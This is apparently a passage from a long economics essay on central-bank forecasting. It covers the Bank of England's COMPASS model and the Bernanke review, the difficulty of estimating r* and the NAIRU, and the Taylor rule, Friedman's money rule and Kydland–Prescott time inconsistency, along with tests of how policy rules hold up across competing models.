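The Bank of England's main model since 2011 has been COMPASS, the Central Organising Model for Projection Analysis and Scenario Simulation. It is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, which derives the path of the whole economy from the choices of households and firms that plan ahead and face random shocks. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) gives the fullest outside account of how the Bank uses COMPASS. In it, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, reviewed the Bank's methods after the inflation of 2021–23.

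COMPASS was fitted to 18 data series when Bernanke examined it. Wages and prices in the model adjust slowly, which is why the policy rate affects output and jobs. Long-run inflation expectations stay fixed at 2%, so simulated inflation tends to return to the target. Bernanke reported that the model brought the economy back to normal too quickly. It also lacked detailed financial and energy sectors.

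The Bank's staff use other models to fill the gaps. Statistical models that extrapolate recent data supply the first two quarters of each forecast, or three for consumer prices. A "sectoral model" estimates how interest rates and asset prices affect households, companies and banks. Others cover wages and unemployment or serve as cross-checks. By the time of Bernanke's visit, the staff used COMPASS mainly to add up the results from other models and keep the totals consistent. They no longer used it even to estimate the effect of a change in interest rates.

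Policymakers also apply judgement, because people notice things that models leave out. After the energy shock, members of the MPC judged that second-round effects on wages were larger and longer-lasting than in the models, and raised the forecasts for pay and inflation.

A correction can hide a fault in the model. If staff have to add half a point to the wage forecast every quarter, the wage equation probably needs repair, but adding the half-point again is quicker. Bernanke found that each forecast started from the previous one, with small changes for new data, and that the committee's judgements accumulated from round to round. He called this incrementalism. Suppose staff forecast 2% inflation in two years' time when the evidence already justifies 4%. If they close 25% of the remaining gap each quarter, their next four forecasts are 2.5%, 2.9%, 3.2% and 3.4%. After a year they are still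 0.6 points too low, although each revision looked reasonable.

Conventions about inputs can also produce errors. The Bank's baseline forecast, known as its central projection, takes the future policy rate from market prices and government policy from official announcements, whether or not the committee believes them. Its February 2021 forecast left out any renewal of the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, though a renewal was widely expected. The government announced one shortly afterwards, and unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast.

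### What the Bernanke review found

The Bank's governing body, the Court, commissioned the review in July 2023. Bernanke and the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office held about 60 interviews, including one with every MPC member. He spent three weeks at the Bank before the November 2023 decision and sat in on the meetings where the committee debated and made it. He also compared the Bank with six other central banks and with outside forecasters.

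For inflation a year ahead, the typical errors in percentage points were as follows. (These are root mean squared errors, which give large misses extra weight. The Fed is missing because it publishes forecasts on a different timetable.)

| Forecaster | 2015–19 | April 2021 – September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 5.01 |
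| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Average of outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

Bernanke saw little reason to single out the Bank, since everyone had missed the surge. But we can't tell from the comparison whether the shocks were unforeseeable or the forecasters all shared the same mistaken ideas. He allowed for the second possibility, writing that any failings of method belonged to central banks in general.

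The Bank's errors in forecasting inflation a year ahead had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the outside forecasters. Averaging two forecasts with equally large errors and that correlation reduces the typical error by less than 1%, compared with 29% if the errors were unrelated. Consulting the outside forecasters therefore gave the Bank almost no protection against error.

Bernanke considered the forecasting infrastructure the most serious problem. Some of the software was out of date, and staff had to move results between models by hand. They were so busy producing the current forecast that they had little time to maintain the models or work out alternatives. The ability to compare models therefore depended on some very ordinary things, such as whether a second run took an hour or a week. His 12 recommendations fall under four headings:

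- **Infrastructure (1–4):** modernise the data software; give model maintenance its own staff and money; replace or thoroughly revamp COMPASS; and make sure the new framework covers how interest rates affect the economy, expectations that may drift from 2%, wages and prices that push each other up, the main sectors, and supply.
- **Decisions (5–7):** trace large forecast errors to their sources and ask regularly whether the models need changing; reward staff for expertise in one area; and give the MPC alternative scenarios alongside the central projection.
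- **Communication (8–11):** publish some of those scenarios; put less emphasis on the central projection; shorten the policy summary; and drop fan charts, which show a range of likely outcomes.
- **Sequence (12):** fix the infrastructure first, with extra resources, and change policymaking and communication more cautiously.

Bernanke left for later the question of whether the Bank of England should publish its own forecasts of the policy rate in place of the market's, as several central banks do. The change would remove one of the awkward conventions, but he thought it too consequential to decide then. He also didn't judge whether the Bank had set the right policy. Eastern Eye reported critics' complaints that Andrew Bailey and his colleagues responded too slowly to surging energy costs. Bernanke found that, with hindsight, all seven central banks he compared had been slow, and that the Bank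 of England had moved before the Fed, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada and Sweden. He said the comparison wasn't meant as a verdict. It doesn't answer the critics, because the other banks may have been too slow by even more.

### What caused the 2022 error

In January 2026 the Bank published the evaluation that Bernanke had asked for. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods, and the Bank released the code and data so that outsiders could check the work.

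In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4% late that year and return to about 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation instead averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), energy prices account for about 4 points, or half, of the error. Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% over 2021 and 2022, and the forecast had assumed a gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77% too low.

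Most of the rest came from the prices other countries charged for their exports. Under the Bank's usual assumptions, the surprise in those prices added nearly 1 point to inflation. The staff think it may have added another 2 points, because firms passed on higher costs faster and more fully than normal. Nobody can blame a forecaster for failing to predict a war, but one who knew every energy and export price in advance would still have missed those 2 points, because the model was wrong about how firms respond.

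The energy figure of "half" needs two qualifications. The staff calculated it with a newer version of COMPASS, whose treatment of energy they had improved after the episode, so it doesn't measure what the 2021 models would have predicted with perfect information. The policy rate also rose by 5.15 points, when markets had expected 0.45, and this held inflation down. The forces pushing inflation up must therefore have been stronger than the 8.2-point error alone implies.

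Energy explains much less of what happened later. For forecasts made since mid-2021, inflation two years later was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than predicted, and wage growth was nearly 3 points higher. Energy prices had fallen faster than assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. The staff attribute much of the persistence to second-round effects, which by one model's estimate added almost 1 point to inflation in late 2023. They also think wage and price setting may have changed more permanently.

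Bernanke suggested that forecast errors might indicate groupthink if they persist because nobody corrects the models or judgements, but not if they come from unpredictable events. On that test, the energy error is mostly excusable, but the long run of inflation forecasts that were too low looks more like groupthink. The evidence isn't conclusive, since there were only five three-year forecasts and their periods overlap. The MPC had also noticed the problem, and its judgements about second-round effects reduced the errors on average, but not by enough.

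The staff found better evidence of incrementalism. If forecasters use all their information, their last revision shouldn't predict their next one. But past revisions predicted later ones for GDP and unemployment. The result for inflation narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), and the result for wages was far from significant. This pattern is consistent with Bernanke's diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because revisions can also follow one another when bad news keeps arriving.

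Over the decade from 2015, the Bank's forecasts were about as good as anyone's. Judgement was most valuable during the pandemic, when it helped the staff estimate current GDP growth with about a third of the error that the models made alone. For inflation a year ahead, a simple model that only extrapolates past inflation made errors about 20% larger than the Bank's, but at two and three years the Bank's forecasts were no more accurate than extrapolation. Since the policy rate has its main effect after one to two years, the Bank had lost much of its advantage at the horizon that mattered most. For unemployment a year ahead, extrapolation did better than the Bank. Extrapolation still can't replace the Bank's models, because it can't estimate what would happen if the committee chose a different rate.

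### What the Bank has changed

On the day Bernanke's review appeared, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. It said it might redevelop COMPASS or adopt a new model with a looser theoretical structure. By January 2026 it had kept COMPASS as its main model and revised it, with a new treatment of energy in use since February 2025. The staff had also built a new model of world export prices and were checking the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. They listed wages, the labour market and inflation expectations as work still to be done. Forecasts had been most persistently wrong in these areas.

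The Bank also changed the central projection from the MPC's "best collective judgement" to a staff proposal that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline. A member who believes in a different model therefore no longer has to negotiate a compromise. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) includes an annex of model-based policy simulations, and its *Monetary Policy Report April 2026* (2026) came with data for scenarios as well as the central projection.

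In one respect, the Bank still faces a choice like the one between models A and B. After the steepest rise in the policy rate for decades, the staff concluded that higher rates had affected GDP sooner than they used to, but that their peak effect was smaller. Yet a separate statistical test suggested that the Bank had underestimated how strongly and quickly higher rates lower inflation. Both findings could be true, since output and inflation needn't move in proportion. The staff warned that the test's result depends on the period chosen and might reflect other influences. They have made rate changes take effect faster in the model they use to compare policies, but they still can't say with much confidence how much raising the policy rate by another percentage point would lower inflation.

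## How can policy aim at quantities nobody can observe?

Even if the Bank of England knew exactly how much raising its policy rate by another percentage point would lower inflation, it would still have to judge how high the rate should go. That judgement depends on quantities nobody can observe. One is the output gap, which Megan Greene thought the Bank's forecasters had overestimated. Another is the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), the unemployment rate below which inflation tends to rise. A third is the natural rate of interest, or r*, the inflation-adjusted rate that would neither stimulate nor restrain the economy.

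In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula, now known as the Taylor rule, that needs two of them:

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The 2 is the inflation target, and the output gap is positive when the economy produces more than it can sustain. Suppose inflation is 3%. With an r* of 0.5% and an output gap of −1%, the rule gives a policy rate of 3.5%. With an r* of 1.5% and a gap of +1%, it gives 5.5%. Both pairs of estimates can lie within the range of error, so two economists could agree on the rule and on every published statistic and still be 2 points apart. (Whether a central bank should follow a rule at all is the subject of section 5. A committee that uses only its judgement still needs some idea of r* to tell whether its policy is tight or loose.)

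The effect of a mistake about r* also doesn't fade over time. If the central bank thinks r* is 1% when it is really 2%, it will keep the policy rate too low until inflation is high enough to make up the difference. Under the Taylor rule, that happens when inflation is 2 points above target, because each point of excess inflation adds only half a point to the inflation-adjusted rate.

### How to estimate r*

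If r* never changed, economists could estimate it by averaging the inflation-adjusted interest rate over a long period in which inflation neither rose nor fell. For the United States, that gives about 3%. But r* probably rises when the economy's long-run growth speeds up, since people who expect higher incomes save less. A trend line through past interest rates doesn't solve this problem, because it overstates r* in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker's Fed raised rates to bring inflation down.

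In *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, Laubach and Williams (2001) instead inferred r* from how interest rates affected the economy. They worked at the Federal Reserve Board and used quarterly American data for 1961–2000. Their method has five steps.

1. Collect the observable data: GDP, inflation without food and energy, import and oil prices, and the Fed's policy rate. Subtract expected inflation from the policy rate to get the real rate.
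2. Assume that this quarter's output gap depends on the gap in the previous two quarters, on how far the real rate was above or below r* in those quarters, and on a random shock.
3. Assume that inflation depends on past inflation, last quarter's output gap, import and oil prices, and another shock.
4. Assume that r* equals a multiple of the economy's trend growth plus everything else that affects it, such as people's willingness to save. Both parts, and the economy's potential output, drift slowly and unpredictably.
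5. Guess the hidden quantities, predict next quarter's GDP and inflation from them, and correct the guesses when the real figures arrive. Repeat for every quarter.

The fifth step uses a standard statistical procedure, the Kalman filter. In a New York Fed speech, Williams described it as "inferring the behavior of an object from its effects on other objects". Suppose the real rate is 2%, the current guess for r* is 1%, and output is stronger than predicted. Something temporary may have boosted spending, the economy may be able to produce more than anyone thought, or r* may be higher than 1%, which would mean policy was restraining the economy less than it seemed. The filter divides the surprise among these explanations according to how much each quantity usually varies, and attributes only a small share to r*.

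Whoever estimates r* has to decide how much it usually varies, and the data are not much help. When Laubach and Williams fitted their model in the ordinary way, the estimates showed no variation in trend growth or in the other part of r*. This is a known fault of the method when the true movements are small. They therefore used separate tests to set how much each part could drift before fitting the rest of the model.

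In their preferred version, estimated r* was about 4.5% in the mid-1960s, 1.25% in the early 1990s and 3.1% at the end of 2000. The average standard error was 2 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 4 points either side of the estimate, which is more than the estimate had moved in forty years.

The estimate is so poor because the real rate's effect on output is small compared with random shocks. On their figures, holding the real rate 1 percentage point above r* lowers output by about 0.1% in a quarter, while the typical random shock to output is about 0.36%. The effect accumulates to nearly 2% if the real rate stays there for many years, but a lot else changes over that time, so it is still hard to isolate.

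### Why the estimate for a past year keeps changing

An economist estimating r* in 2000 can't tell whether that year's strong growth will last. By 2005 she can, so she revises her estimate for 2000 even though the data for that year haven't changed. Laubach and Williams compared estimates that used only earlier data with estimates that used the whole period. The two typically differed by 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than r* varied over the period (0.8). Only about a tenth of the remaining error disappeared each quarter, so roughly two-thirds was left after a year. These figures understate the problem, because even the "real-time" estimates used model coefficients from the full forty years.

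Statistical agencies also revise the data, and economists revise the models. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* offers separate downloads for the estimates made at the time and the current ones. New York Fed staff last re-ran the model on 27 August 2026, using a version adapted after the pandemic. The page states that the results are not official Fed forecasts.

The choice of model can matter as much as hindsight. When Laubach and Williams added data on hours worked to their model, their estimates for the end of 2000 rose from 3.1% to 4.0% for r* and from −1.0% to +0.6% for the output gap. Together, these changes raise the Taylor rule's interest rate by about 1.8 percentage points, close to the difference in the made-up example above.

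### How precisely can anyone know the NAIRU?

The simplest way to estimate the NAIRU is to plot how much inflation changed each year against unemployment the year before, draw the best straight line, and see where it crosses zero. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy*, did this for 1962–1995 and got

change in inflation = 2.73 − 0.44 × unemployment rate.

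The estimated NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which inflation is steady, is 2.73 ÷ 0.44, or 6.2%. Allowing for oil prices, delayed effects and a NAIRU that moves over time lowered the estimate for the mid-1990s to between 5.5% and 5.9%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.3% to 7.3%, and even the narrowest interval among the main estimates ran from 4.8% to 6.6%.

They were much surer of how strongly unemployment affects inflation. They estimated that a fall in unemployment from 5.5% to 4.5% would raise inflation by about 0.9 percentage points in the first year and 1.5 points over two years. So economists had good evidence that lower unemployment raises inflation, but poor evidence about the unemployment rate at which this begins.

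Robert Gordon thought the uncertainty was exaggerated. In *The Time-Varying NAIRU and its Implications for Economic Policy* (1996), he put the NAIRU at 5.7% and argued that a range of 3 points didn't fit the American economy's behaviour in the late 1980s and early 1990s. But a few years of steady inflation are weaker evidence than they seem, because a fall in import prices can hide the effect of low unemployment. Staiger and colleagues found nine years between 1963 and 1995 in which inflation barely changed, even though unemployment the year before had ranged from 3.8% to 7.5%.

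### Did a wrong output gap cause the inflation of the 1970s?

Taylor had argued that his rule would have prevented the Fed's mistakes of the 1970s, because it called for much higher interest rates than the Fed set. But he had used modern data. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, recalculated the rule for each quarter from late 1968 to 1979, using figures from government publications of the time. The recalculated rates were close to those the Fed set.

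Most of the difference came from the output gap. Official estimates exaggerated the economy's unused capacity by about 2 points in 1969 and by more than 10 in 1975. Because the rule gives the gap a weight of one half, that lowers the recommended policy rate by 1 point in 1969 and by more than 5 in 1975. Orphanides traced the error to three sources:

- Early figures for actual output were too low, which accounts for perhaps 5 points of the error in 1975.
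- Government economists expected potential output to keep growing by 4% or more a year, as output had in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth averaged 2.8% from 1970 to 1998.
- They took the natural rate of unemployment (another name for the NAIRU) to be 4%. Modern estimates for that period are about 6%.

Estimates of the output gap did affect decisions. In August 1970 the FOMC was evenly split over whether to cut rates further, with inflation still above 4%. One governor argued that without a cut, output would be 5.5–6% below potential by the following spring, and the committee cut rates. Orphanides calculated that under the Taylor rule, a permanent 6-point error in the gap would be enough to hold inflation at 8% instead of 2%.

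Taylor replied that the official estimates had been politicised since the late 1960s and that serious analysts, including the Fed's chairman Arthur Burns, ignored them. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, made a more testable argument from the economic research of the time, most of which put the natural rate at about 5.5% by 1975. Economists then assumed that each point of unemployment above the natural rate meant output 3% below potential. An official who thought the natural rate was 4%, when the modern estimate is 6.2%, would therefore have set the policy rate about 3 points too low because of that error, while one who believed the research would have set it only 1 point too low. With gap estimates that matched the research, the Taylor rule called for higher rates than the Fed set.

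These findings conflict less than they seem to. Few economists disputed the official numbers in 1970, but by 1975 those numbers were out of date and better ones had been published. The Fed may have partly adjusted, since in 1976 it kept its rate about 2 percentage points above what the official output gap implied. The government cut its estimate of potential output by 4% in January 1977. The reply is therefore convincing for the mid-1970s but much less so for the start of the decade.

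A bigger difficulty for Orphanides's account is that the inflation problem began earlier. Levin and Taylor (2013), in *Falling Behind the Curve*, point to a survey of business economists whose expected inflation rose from about 1% in 1964 to about 4% by 1970. They blame the Fed for repeatedly raising rates and then giving up before inflation had fallen for good. Nelson (2022), in *How Did It Happen?*, instead blames the belief among American and British officials that restraining demand was neither effective nor necessary for controlling inflation. *The Great Inflation of the seventies* gives much the same explanation but accepts errors in estimating the output gap as a supplementary cause. This belief and the errors would have reinforced each other, because officials who blamed trade unions and oil producers for inflation had no reason to take it as a sign that their estimate of the gap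 was wrong.

### Official estimates since then

Economists still tend to overestimate slack in the economy. Grigoli, Herman and colleagues found in *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy* that the International Monetary Fund's country teams overestimate it, especially in recessions, and that the uncertainty lasts several years. The teams could have predicted only a small share of the later revisions to their estimates, so a central bank can't simply subtract the usual bias.

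In 2009 economists disagreed about whether American interest rates should be far below zero, had that been possible. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell report that Taylor calculated a policy rate of 0.5%, while Glenn Rudebusch, a Fed economist, calculated −5%. Taylor thought output was 4% below potential, and Rudebusch's figures implied 7.7%. The difference between these estimates explains only about a third of the disagreement over rates. Most of the rest arose because Rudebusch used a version of the Taylor rule that gave the shortfall in output twice the weight.

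The Fed's next big revision went the other way. In 2012 the middle estimate among FOMC members and the other Reserve Bank presidents was that unemployment could settle at about 5.5% in the long run. By the end of 2019 they had cut it to 4.1%, because actual unemployment had fallen to 3.5% and inflation was still below 2%. If each point of unemployment corresponds to 2% of output, that revision lowers the Taylor rule's policy rate by 1.4 points. Over the same years their middle estimate of the neutral policy rate, which is r* plus 2% inflation, fell from 4.25% to 2.5%. (The experience helped persuade the Fed to change its wording on employment in 2020, which section 10 covers.)

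By December 2025 the middle estimate of the neutral rate was back up to 3%, and individual estimates ran from 2.6% to 3.9%, which implies an r* between 0.6% and 1.9%. That range covers only the officials' best guesses, each of which has its own margin of error. The Bank of England put Britain's neutral rate at 2–3% in 2018, and its officials have tended to give higher figures since. The British policy rate of November 2026, at 4%, would be clearly restrictive if the neutral rate were 2.5% but barely restrictive if it were 3.75%.

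### Does r* depend on what the central bank did before?

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, have raised the more basic objection that central banks' own decisions can affect the estimates of r*, which they say they follow and do not choose. Suppose inflation stays low because imports are cheap, even though interest rates are low. A model that leaves out part of the import effect will then produce a lower estimate of r*. The central bank responds by keeping rates low for longer, which adds more years of low rates to the data behind the next estimate.

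The Laubach–Williams method guards against the crudest form of this mistake because it takes account of output and inflation rather than just averaging past rates. But it can't help if its equation for inflation is wrong. That worry is reasonable, because the estimated effect of the output gap on inflation was not statistically significant in Laubach and Williams's preferred version.

Past policy might also change r*. Years of low rates could encourage households and firms to borrow so much that they can no longer afford higher rates. A low estimate of r* would then be correct, but r* would be low partly because of the central bank's own policy.

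Surveys don't solve the problem either. *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest* proposes using central banks' surveys of market participants, which need no model of the economy. But participants form their views partly by listening to the central bank, so their answers are not independent evidence.

### Relying less on the estimates

One response is to move slowly. Section 3 showed that uncertainty about how far inflation has to fall does not in itself justify a smaller rise in the policy rate. The case for caution here is that a raw estimate of the gap usually exaggerates its size. If the error is typically as large as the gap, a committee that measures a gap of −4% should expect a true gap of about −2% and respond to that. Moving in steps also gives better data time to arrive. But at the speed of correction Laubach and Williams found, half of an error about r* would remain after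 a year and a half, and a central bank that waits that long can fall badly behind.

Another response is to watch inflation itself. Staiger and colleagues recommended something similar, using many indicators instead of one. They found that forecasters who assumed a NAIRU of 4.5%, 5.5% or 6.5% would have predicted the next year's inflation about equally well, but their forecasts for two years ahead differed by up to 0.7 points. Waiting for inflation to move also means acting late, because of the lag described in section 1.

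A central bank can also respond to changes in unemployment or output instead of their level. For example:

change in policy rate = 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − change in unemployment rate

If inflation is 3% and unemployment has fallen by 0.2 points, the central bank raises its rate by 0.7 points. It doesn't need estimates of r* or the NAIRU, because it keeps adjusting the rate until inflation is 2% and unemployment is steady. This approach would have helped in the 1970s. The official estimate of the output gap was wrong by more than 10 points in 1975, but the error had built up over six years, so the estimated yearly change was wrong by only about 1.3 points on average.

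The drawback is that this rule ignores the level of unemployment, which matters to people. If unemployment were stuck at 8% with inflation at 2%, the rule would leave the policy rate unchanged. If unemployment then began to fall, the rule would raise the rate while millions of people were still out of work. It may also raise the rate too far, because it keeps raising it until inflation is back at target, even though earlier increases have yet to take full effect.

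Poor estimates may still be better than none. Laubach and Williams simulated a central bank that followed the Taylor rule from the 1960s to the 1990s and scored it on how much inflation, output and interest rates fluctuated. Compared with knowing the true r*, the score was 34% worse using r* as estimated at the time and 53% worse assuming a constant 3%. The simulation somewhat overstates the value of the estimates, since it assumed that their own model was correct and that the central bank knew potential output exactly.

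## Is a fixed rule safer than judgement when models are disputed?

The simulated central bank at the end of section 4 followed the Taylor rule exactly for decades. A real committee can depart from any formula when it sees a reason to, and economists who want to remove that freedom have two different arguments. Milton Friedman thought that policymakers know too little to use it well, while Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott thought that policymakers would misuse it even if they knew everything.

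### Friedman's argument from ignorance

Friedman proposed that the central bank increase the money supply (cash and bank deposits) by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the economy was doing. Central banks have poor information and imperfect tools, so an attempt to soften a recession may take effect late and strengthen the next boom. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, he reasoned that steady money growth would at least keep monetary policy from doing harm.

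In the early 1950s Friedman worked out how good policy has to be before it helps. Suppose that output would fluctuate with a standard deviation of *s* if the central bank did nothing, and that policy adds fluctuations of its own with a standard deviation of *p*. If the correlation between the two is *r*, the variance of output is

*s*² + *p*² + 2*rsp*.

Policy reduces this variance only if the correlation *r* is below −*p* / (2*s*). If policy is as strong as the business cycle, *r* must be below −0.5. Policy timed no better than chance increases the variance.

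But a modest response can still help. With a correlation of only −0.4, a response 40% as strong as the cycle cuts the variance by 16%. So ignorance mostly justifies small responses, as in Brainard's argument in section 3. It doesn't explain why policymakers should be bound by a rule, since a committee that knows its limits can choose to do little. In a 1988 survey, Stanley Fischer thought the general case for rules had been weaker until 1977, because a central bank with discretion could adopt any policy that a rule would prescribe.

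### The argument from temptation

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, supplied a reason for binding policymakers that doesn't depend on ignorance. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, and it may announce that it will never pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the sensible choice. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying for dams that a ban on building would have made unnecessary. (Promises by AI companies to hold back under stated conditions may face a similar problem, which section 13 takes up.)

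Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Robert Barro and David Gordon turned the monetary version into a simple model in 1983:

1. Unemployment falls below its normal rate only by the amount that inflation exceeds what people expected. If they expect 1% and get 3%, it falls by 2 points.
2. The policymaker wants unemployment *k* points below normal and also dislikes inflation, to which it gives a weight of *a*. If inflation is π and people expected πᵉ, its loss is (*k* − π + πᵉ)² + *a*π².
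3. People have already formed their expectations, so the policymaker takes πᵉ as fixed. The loss is then smallest when π = (*k* + πᵉ) / (1 + *a*).
4. People know how the policymaker thinks and expect exactly that. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives π = *k* / *a*, with unemployment at its normal rate.

With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, inflation is 2 percentage points above the ideal rate (4% if the ideal is 2%), with no gain in employment. The policymaker's loss is 3. It would be 1 if people believed a promise to keep inflation at the ideal rate. But once they believed it, the policymaker could cut the loss to 0.33 by raising inflation to 0.67 points above that rate. People can work this out, so they don't believe the promise.

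The argument assumes that the policymaker wants unemployment below its normal rate. If *k* is zero, inflation is zero even without a rule. The argument also assumes that people forecast inflation correctly on average, which Kydland and Prescott admitted was "still open to debate". And it holds only if unexpected inflation alone lowers unemployment, which is one of the three accounts that the simulated central bank in section 3 had to choose between. The argument therefore depends on a disputed model, though it doesn't require policymakers to be ignorant.

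A policymaker who expects to be in office next year also has a reputation to protect. In the example, breaking a trusted promise lowers this year's loss by 0.67. If people then expect 2% inflation next year, that year's loss rises by 2. Keeping the promise is therefore better if the policymaker gives next year's loss more than a third of the weight of this year's.

Central bank independence mostly works by reducing *k*. A government facing an election may want a boom, while officials with fixed terms and an inflation target have less reason to. In Britain the Chancellor defines price stability, so the MPC can't give itself an easier target. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 2 in the example would cut inflation from 2% to 0.5%. But these central bankers would also do less to protect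 jobs when an oil shock raised inflation and unemployment together.

It is hard to say how much of the inflation of the 1970s came from temptation. A central bank that overestimates slack in the economy, as the Fed did, will also produce too much inflation while believing it is doing its job.

### What happened to the money targets

In October 1979 Paul Volcker's Fed stopped steering the policy rate closely and tried instead to control the growth of money, measured mainly by M1, or cash and checking accounts. The policy rate then swung widely, averaging 17.6% in April 1980, 9% in July and 19% the following January. Inflation fell from nearly 15% in the spring of 1980 to below 4% at the end of 1982, after a recession that pushed unemployment to almost 11%.

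Friedman's rule depends on a stable relation between money and spending. Total spending grows at roughly the growth rate of money plus the growth rate of velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar is spent on the economy's output. M1 velocity had risen by about 3% a year for three decades, so 4% money growth would have meant about 7% more spending. If velocity falls by 3% instead, the same money growth raises spending by only 1%, which is hardly enough to avoid a recession. More generally, according to the economics blog Uneasy Money, when people want to hold more money and the central bank doesn't supply it, the economy has to adjust to a disturbance that policy created.

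Fixed targets for money growth became unreliable in the early 1980s, when the link between money and spending changed. From 1981, banks throughout the United States could pay interest on checking accounts, and people put savings into them that they didn't intend to spend. M1, a measure of money that includes checking accounts, grew quickly in 1982 while velocity fell, and an unchanged target would have required the Fed to tighten policy in a deep recession. The Fed set the M1 target aside that October. The British government had similar trouble with a broader measure of money, which grew much faster than its target in 1980–81 even as inflation came down. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said his bank had given up the money measures because they had stopped working.

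Friedman objected that the Fed had never tried his rule, since money growth became more erratic after 1979. He was right, but steadier growth of M1 wouldn't have stopped velocity from falling. His rule relied on a single relation, between money and spending, that turned out to be unstable, so it required more knowledge of the economy than a fixed rule had seemed to need.

### Trying one rule in several models

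If every rule relies on some model, it makes sense to look for one that works tolerably in many. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tried this with four models of the American economy:

- the Fuhrer–Moore model, a small one in which both inflation and output are slow to change;
- the MSR model, in which inflation is slow to change but output recovers faster;
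- John Taylor's multicountry model, in which inflation fades within about a year;
- the Fed staff's own model, which has the most detail on jobs, incomes and productive capacity.

For each model, they searched for the rule that kept inflation and output steadiest without making interest rates more erratic than they had been in practice. Then they put that rule into the other models. Most of the rules had the form

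policy rate = *ρ* × last quarter's rate + (1 − *ρ*) × (r\* + inflation) + *α* × (inflation − target) + *β* × output gap.

The Taylor rule is the special case in which *ρ* is zero. When *ρ* is 1, r\* drops out and the rule gives only the change in the policy rate. The best value of *ρ* was between 0.84 and 1.1 in all four models. In the Fed staff's model, raising *ρ* from 0 to 1 could reduce the standard deviation of output by one percentage point.

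A high *ρ* works well because households and firms in these models look ahead. A small interest rate rise that they expect to last can push up long-term borrowing costs, and so restrain spending, as much as a large rise they expect to be brief.

Complicated rules did no better overall than simple ones. A rule with 12 settings, tuned to the MSR model, performed only slightly better in that model than a rule with three. It performed much worse in Taylor's model because the extra settings had fitted it to peculiarities of the MSR model.

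A further test added a small model built from the choices of forward-looking households and firms. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, found that a rule tuned to the Fuhrer–Moore model could produce a loss 831% above the benchmark in the new one. They then looked for a compromise and arrived at

change in policy rate = 0.4 × (forecast inflation − target) + 0.4 × output gap,

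where the forecast is for a year ahead. If that forecast is 1 point above target and the output gap is +1%, the central bank raises its rate by 0.8 points this quarter. For two of the four sets of priorities they tried, the loss was no more than 20% above the benchmark in any of the five models. But for a central bank that cared only about inflation, it was 379% above in the MSR model.

### When the models differ more deeply

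People in all five models form rational expectations, so the tests left out one of the main disputes in macroeconomics. *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) covers that dispute. In one of its models, which is forward-looking, inflation and output depend on what people expect to happen. In another, which is backward-looking, they depend only on the past, so promises about future policy have no effect. A third model mixes the two.

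The table shows how much each rule's loss exceeded the lowest achievable loss in each model, for a central bank that gives equal weight to inflation and output and half that weight to sudden changes in its interest rate.

| Rule | *ρ* | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to forward-looking model | 1.5 | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Tuned to mixed model | 0.9 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
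| Tuned to backward-looking model | 0.1 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Smallest average loss | 0.6 | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Smallest worst loss | 0.9 | 27% | 10% | 89% |

The same measure of loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams therefore considered an excess of 25% or even 50% satisfactory and anything much above 100% unacceptable.

A *ρ* of 1.5 means that any gap between the real policy rate and r\* grows by half each quarter unless inflation or output pulls it back. In a forward-looking model, people anticipate the drastic tightening and restrain prices and spending early, so it never has to happen. In the backward-looking model nobody anticipates it, so the central bank keeps tightening while its earlier rises are still taking effect, then has to reverse, and the swings get larger. Even a *ρ* of 1, which the 1998 tests had favoured, usually makes the backward-looking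 model unstable.

A compromise rule with a *ρ* of 0.6 did well in all three models, and in five others that had played no part in choosing it the excess loss was between 5% and 52%. It was less successful for a central bank that cared only about inflation and smooth interest rates. The average excess loss was then between 57% and 75%, because the models called for quite different responses to the output gap. (The rule with the smallest worst loss looks poor in the backward-looking model because it minimises the size of the largest loss, and even the best policy leaves a large loss in the mixed model.)

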